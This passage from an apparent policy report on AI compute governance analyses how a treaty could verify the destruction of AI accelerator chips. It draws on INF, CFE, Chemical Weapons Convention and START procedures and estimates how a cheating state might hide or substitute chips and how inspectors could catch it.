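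Destroying declared chips makes hidden ones more important. The next table compares State A, which left 60,000 newer chips off its list, with an honest country that declared the same stock and made the same cut. The last column assumes that State A connects all its chips into one efficient cluster for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in the Miotti and Aguirre proposals.

| Cut in declared computing power | Honest country keeps | State A keeps | State A's advantage | State A's time to 10²⁷ operations |
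|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 760,000 | 9% | 15 days |
| 14% (older chips only) | 600,000 | 660,000 | 10% | 18 days |
| 50% | 350,000 | 410,000 | 17% | 28 days |
| 90% | 70,000 | 130,000 | 86% | 89 days |
| 100% | 0 | 60,000 | – | 193 days |

Deeper cuts slow a breakout but increase the cheater's advantage over honest countries. Which effect matters more depends on the treaty's purpose. If two rivals mainly want to preserve a balance of power, State A's 86 per cent advantage after a 90 per cent cut could be worse than having no agreement. If they want to prevent a dangerous training run by anyone, the extra months are valuable. Scher and colleagues take the second view, and argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

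Their own training limit is so low that State A's hidden chips could exceed it within hours, even if every declared chip were destroyed. Enforcing the limit therefore depends on finding the hidden chips.

Parties should therefore base the depth of the cuts on how accurately they can count chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Plan A's designers estimate that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. For State A, that would leave about 16,000 untraced, or 23 per cent of the 70,000 H100-equivalents that an honest country would have left after a 90 per cent cut. But even with good records from chip makers, the material balance described earlier would reliably expose only hidden stocks of about 80,000 chips or more, which is more than the honest country's entire remaining stock.

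Destruction has one advantage over counting because State A has to hand over the chips it claims to have. If the treaty required State A to destroy every chip on its list, it would have to bring back the 10,000 it had moved or admit they were missing. But the 60,000 it never listed would remain hidden, so the other parties could refuse to go beyond the first stage until State A had explained the gap in its material balance.

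## Destroying chips so that inspectors can confirm it

If the parties agree that State A will destroy its 400,000 older accelerators, other governments will want proof. Article V, paragraph 7 of MIRI's draft bans unsupervised destruction. It also requires owners to use methods that the agreement's technical body has approved and to record the destruction in a certificate for that body. The draft leaves the details to an annex that negotiators would have to write. The missile, tank and chemical weapons treaties already have such annexes, and much of their content could apply to chips.

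### What earlier treaties counted as destroyed

The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) set a procedure for each type of missile. Crews burned the rocket stages of a Pershing II or an SS-20, or blew them up, and then crushed or burned any motor cases and nozzles that survived. They cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They also had to cut the launching mechanisms in two at points that were not assembly joints, because a launcher that had only been unbolted could be bolted back together.

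A party could also destroy missiles by launching them, one at a time and at least six hours apart. It could not collect data from these launches, except for range safety, so they were of little use as tests. Before each elimination, an inspector from the other side confirmed the type and number of missiles and could look inside the launch canisters. Inspectors watched burning stages continuously until the fire was out. The inspection team's leader and a host representative then confirmed the result in writing.

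The protocol let a party remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before the missile reached the elimination site. The treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling warheads, so each government kept the most dangerous part of the weapon. Negotiators could accept this because the treaty limited missiles.

The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) gave states more choice of method but required results that an inspector could measure. A state that cut up a tank had to sever the gun barrel within 100 millimetres of the breech. If it crushed the tank, the hull and turret each had to lose at least 20 per cent of their width. If it used a wrecking ball, the hull had to crack in at least three places and the turret in at least one. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the protocol explains that a state could use TNT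 or plastic explosive, as long as the damage met the standard.

States had to present each tank as a complete assembly of hull, turret and gun, but could keep and reuse other parts. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could record factory serial numbers or add their own marks before destruction began, then look for them on the wreckage. The state had to keep the wreckage for at least three days after the end of each reporting period, unless inspectors had finished with it sooner.

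The CFE Treaty also let states convert some vehicles into bulldozers, fire engines, cranes and other civilian machines. A state could convert up to 5.7 per cent of its tanks or 150 tanks, whichever was more, with a maximum of 750. For armoured combat vehicles, the limit was 15 per cent, with a maximum of 3,000.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines destruction as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons. States choose their own method, but they may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits, and they may destroy them only at designated facilities. Inspectors visit each facility at least 240 days before it starts work, and they can enter at least 60 days before it opens to install and test their instruments. Once it is running, they can watch the weapons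 arrive, check the holding area, follow the process and examine what remains, including the mutilated metal parts.

### What a workshop could salvage from an accelerator

Negotiators would have to decide which parts of an accelerator to destroy. The processor die, a single piece of silicon, measures 814 square millimetres in an H100, about the size of a large postage stamp. It shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the package is soldered to a circuit board.

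| Part | How a workshop could reuse it | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die | Move it, in its package, to another board | Destroy |
| High-bandwidth memory | Detach it for use with another processor, which is difficult | Destroy |
| Package | Little use without the die and memory | Destroy with them |
| Circuit board | Fit it with a processor from another board | Destroy after inspectors record its serial number |
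| Rest of the server | Use the ordinary processors, power supplies and fans in other computers | Owner may keep |

GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that remove valuable silicon from the dead boards of banned graphics processors and modify it by hand. A processor may therefore still be usable after its board has stopped working.

Old chips can also be valuable. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June 2026 that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 had tripled in price in China and were selling for up to $82,000. If such a server holds eight accelerators, that is about $10,000 each. State A's older chips are somewhat less powerful than the A100, and their owners would receive about $7,750 per chip at the compensation rate in the previous section. An owner or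 a dishonest worker might therefore earn more by selling a chip than by destroying it.

These prices also count against Baker's idea of storing chips until they are obsolete. The A100 shows that five years may not be long enough, especially if a treaty restricts the supply of newer chips.

Commercial recyclers would need supervision too. In 2020 Apple sued a Canadian recycler, GEEP, alleging that at least 100,000 of the more than 500,000 iPhones, iPads and watches Apple had sent it for destruction had been resold. Apple had noticed that many of the devices were still connecting to mobile networks. GEEP blamed rogue employees.

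The CFE rule on complete assemblies would make it easier to enforce the ban on unauthorised salvage in MIRI's draft. State A would have to present each processor with all its memory stacks, still in the package and on the board. Otherwise it could hand over bare boards and keep the processors. The technical body could give standing permission to salvage ordinary server parts, since they have many other uses and destroying them would only add to the cost.

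### Breaking the silicon

Paragraph 7 also allows owners to make chips "permanently inoperable". They could do this in several ways, some of which would leave inspectors with poor evidence.

| Method | Could State A undo it? | Could inspectors confirm it by eye? | Could they still count the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the chip with firmware | Possibly, if it has another way in | No | Yes |
| Burn out circuits with excess voltage | Probably not, but some parts may survive | No | Yes |
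| Remove the package from the board | Yes, by soldering it back on | Yes | Yes |
| Punch through the die and every memory stack | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes |
| Shred the board | No | Yes | No |
| Melt the board | No | Yes | No |

The package is soldered to the board, so it can be removed and later reattached. Any cut therefore has to go through the silicon. Punching meets the convention's requirement that destruction be irreversible, and inspectors can still match each broken chip to its serial number. Shredding is more thorough, but it leaves fragments that inspectors cannot count.

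State A could therefore punch the chips first and shred them once the inspectors had counted them. The treaty could define the required damage, as the CFE protocol did. For example, it could require a hole at least 10 millimetres wide through the die and another through each memory stack. In an H100, the first hole would remove about a tenth of the die and break the wiring around it. A small crack would be weaker evidence of destruction, because chip makers design large processors to work with some of their circuits switched off.

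The size of the shredded pieces would then matter less. To prevent data recovery, the US National Security Agency requires solid-state drives that have held classified data to be reduced to particles of 2 millimetres or less. Shredding an H100's die to that size would produce about 200 pieces. A treaty could allow much larger pieces, because it only needs to stop the chip from computing, which the punch has already done. An intelligence agency might still prefer the finer standard for its own chips, in case they contain stored keys. A smelter could recover copper and gold from fragments of either size.

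Converting chips to civilian use would be much harder than turning a tank into a bulldozer. A firmware limit on what the chip can run leaves the hardware unchanged. State A could cut the connections that let chips exchange data quickly, but slower connections do not prevent serious AI work. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with deliberately slowed connections. Until there is a hardware limit that a state cannot remove, a chip treaty should probably not count conversion as elimination.

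### From the data centre to the certificate

Baker proposes "elimination inspections" to catch a state that falsely reports melting its chips. Inspectors would be present while the operator followed a set procedure, and unattended cameras or other sensors would monitor the facility. Baker does not specify the procedure, but the treaty texts suggest one with eight steps.

1. Identify the chips. State A lists the identity numbers and locations of the chips it will destroy in the next period. CFE states gave this kind of notice at least 15 days ahead, for periods of 30 to 90 days. Inspectors compare the list with the register and with the chips in the racks. From then on, State A may move these chips only to destroy them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for declared weapons in storage.

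2. Test them. While the servers are still connected, inspectors give each chip the same short calculation test as in the baseline inspections. They list chips that do not respond separately.

3. Seal them. Technicians remove the servers and pack them in crates. Inspectors put a numbered, tamper-evident seal on each crate and record which chips are inside.

4. Transport them. Under the convention, a state tells inspectors at least four hours before each shipment leaves storage, with the types and quantities of weapons on board. Baker suggests cameras for chips in transit and GPS devices for the vehicles. Inspectors check the seals and contents on arrival.

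5. Destroy them. Workers take the boards out of the servers and punch through each die and memory stack in front of the inspectors, with cameras recording.

6. Inspect the remains. Inspectors read the serial numbers again and examine the holes. Workers then shred the boards, and inspectors weigh the fragments and compare the result with the weight of the boards.

7. Certify the destruction. A representative of State A and the leader of the inspection team sign a certificate that lists each chip's identity number, where it came from, its test result, and the date and method of destruction.

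8. Strike the chips from the register. State A removes them in its next 90-day update, and the technical body keeps their numbers permanently on a list of destroyed chips.

Inspectors under the START treaty read a missile's unique identifier and then watched its elimination, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996). The permanent list in the last step would work like Apple's network check. If an inspector later found a working chip with a number on the list, State A could not explain it as a clerical error in a current register. For chips with private keys, a valid reply signed with the key of a chip listed as destroyed would be equally hard to explain.

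Transport is the weakest part of this sequence because the chips leave a building that inspectors know well. Scher and Thiergart propose that firms document every transfer and storage of components in the chip supply chain, and the same records could cover a chip's trip to destruction. Alternatively, a mobile team could destroy the chips at each data centre, because punching an accelerator does not release anything like nerve agent. Data-destruction companies already drive shredders to their customers to shred hard drives, and the INF protocol allowed parties to destroy training missiles on site. But inspectors would have to set up their cameras again at every stop, and State A's older chips could be spread over many of its 200 sites.

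If State A uses fixed plants, it should have more than one and should not be able to choose which plant receives a crate. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending newly made security processors to randomly chosen testing facilities. If inspectors also assigned crates to plants at random, a corrupt official would not know which plant's staff to bribe.

### State A's 400,000 older chips

If State A spread the work over three years of 250 working days each, it would destroy about 533 chips a day. These would arrive in about 67 eight-chip servers weighing around nine tonnes in total, which would fit on one lorry.

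State A might try to keep some working chips by handing over dummies. If 1 per cent of the 400,000 were dummies, it would keep 4,000 chips, or 1,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to exceed MIRI's training limit in 12 days, as the section on definitions showed. By the formula used for the baseline inspections, testing 230 chips at random would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy.

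The timing of those tests matters as much as their number. If inspectors spread 230 tests over three years, they would test a chip about every third working day and take 326 working days, on average, to find the first dummy. By then they would have certified about 174,000 chips, including some 1,700 dummies. If they did 230 tests a month, or about 11 each working day, they would find the first dummy after about nine working days on average and have a 90 per cent chance of finding one in any given month.

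Inspectors could probably test every chip. If connecting and testing a server took half an hour, the day's 67 servers would take about 33 hours, which five test benches could complete in an eight-hour shift. Sampling would then be useful mainly for slower checks, such as taking a processor out of its package to examine it under a microscope.

Chips that have already failed are harder to check. If 3 per cent of State A's older chips were dead, about 16 would arrive each day, and inspectors could not use a calculation to confirm that they were the chips on the register. State A says it scrapped 40,000 chips before the treaty. If it had secretly kept some of them, it could attach serial numbers from the register and present them as recent failures. Inspectors could not detect this with a microscope, because the silicon would be genuine.

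Seals attached at the baseline inspection would be the best protection. Inspectors would accept a dead chip as the listed one if its seal was intact, and the owner would have to explain a broken seal. Sealing whole servers would take about 50,000 seals for the older chips, roughly twice as many as the IAEA has in place. An owner could then open a server for repairs only in front of an inspector or a camera.

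Inspectors can also check the proportion of dead chips. In an average month, State A would present about 11,100 chips. If 3 per cent were dead, that would be 333 chips, and chance would rarely move the number by more than about 36 either way. If another 1 per cent were dead chips from the scrap heap, the total would rise to about 444. Inspectors would notice the difference only if they knew the rate without cheating. A baseline test of 1,000 chips would measure that rate to within about one percentage point, so a rate of 4 per cent would be suspicious but would not prove cheating.

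The process would cost little compared with compensating the chips' owners. If it needed 40 technicians, guards and inspectors at $100,000 a year each, they would cost $12 million over three years, or $30 a chip, while compensation would come to about $3.1 billion. The staffing figures are invented and the estimate leaves out the plant and its equipment, but a cost ten times higher would still be only about 4 per cent of the compensation.

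The work itself does not require three years either. To finish in 90 days, State A would have to process about 4,400 chips a day, or 556 servers weighing 72 tonnes. If testing each server took half an hour, inspectors would need 35 test benches on a single shift, or 12 running around the clock. The preparations could take longer than the destruction. If a chip treaty copied the convention's rule that inspectors must first visit a plant 240 days before it starts work, State A could not begin for eight months. Plants that destroy chips are simple enough to justify a much shorter period.

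### What the certificates would establish

A certificate from this procedure would be strong evidence that particular chips no longer exist, but the treaty would also need a rule for chips that State A says it has lost. Under the INF protocol, a party had to report a missile lost or destroyed in an accident within 48 hours, giving its approximate location and the circumstances, and the other side could inspect the site. A warehouse fire could reduce thousands of accelerators to a mass of burnt boards, and if the treaty accepted the owner's count, a state could start a fire to explain missing chips. Inspectors could instead certify only the processors they found in the debris and leave the rest on the register as missing. That would be hard on an honest owner whose chips had burned completely, but Iraq's unsupervised destruction shows how difficult it is to resolve such a claim years later.

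The certificates cover only the chips that State A presented. If the 10,000 chips it moved from a declared site were newer models, it could destroy all 400,000 older ones without revealing that any were missing. If it had moved older chips, it might try to present substitutes for them. Its unlisted stock contains only newer chips, which would fail a test against the specimens of the older model. State A might succeed by repairing and relabelling scrapped chips of the older model, but only if it had 10,000 of them and inspectors had not sealed the originals.
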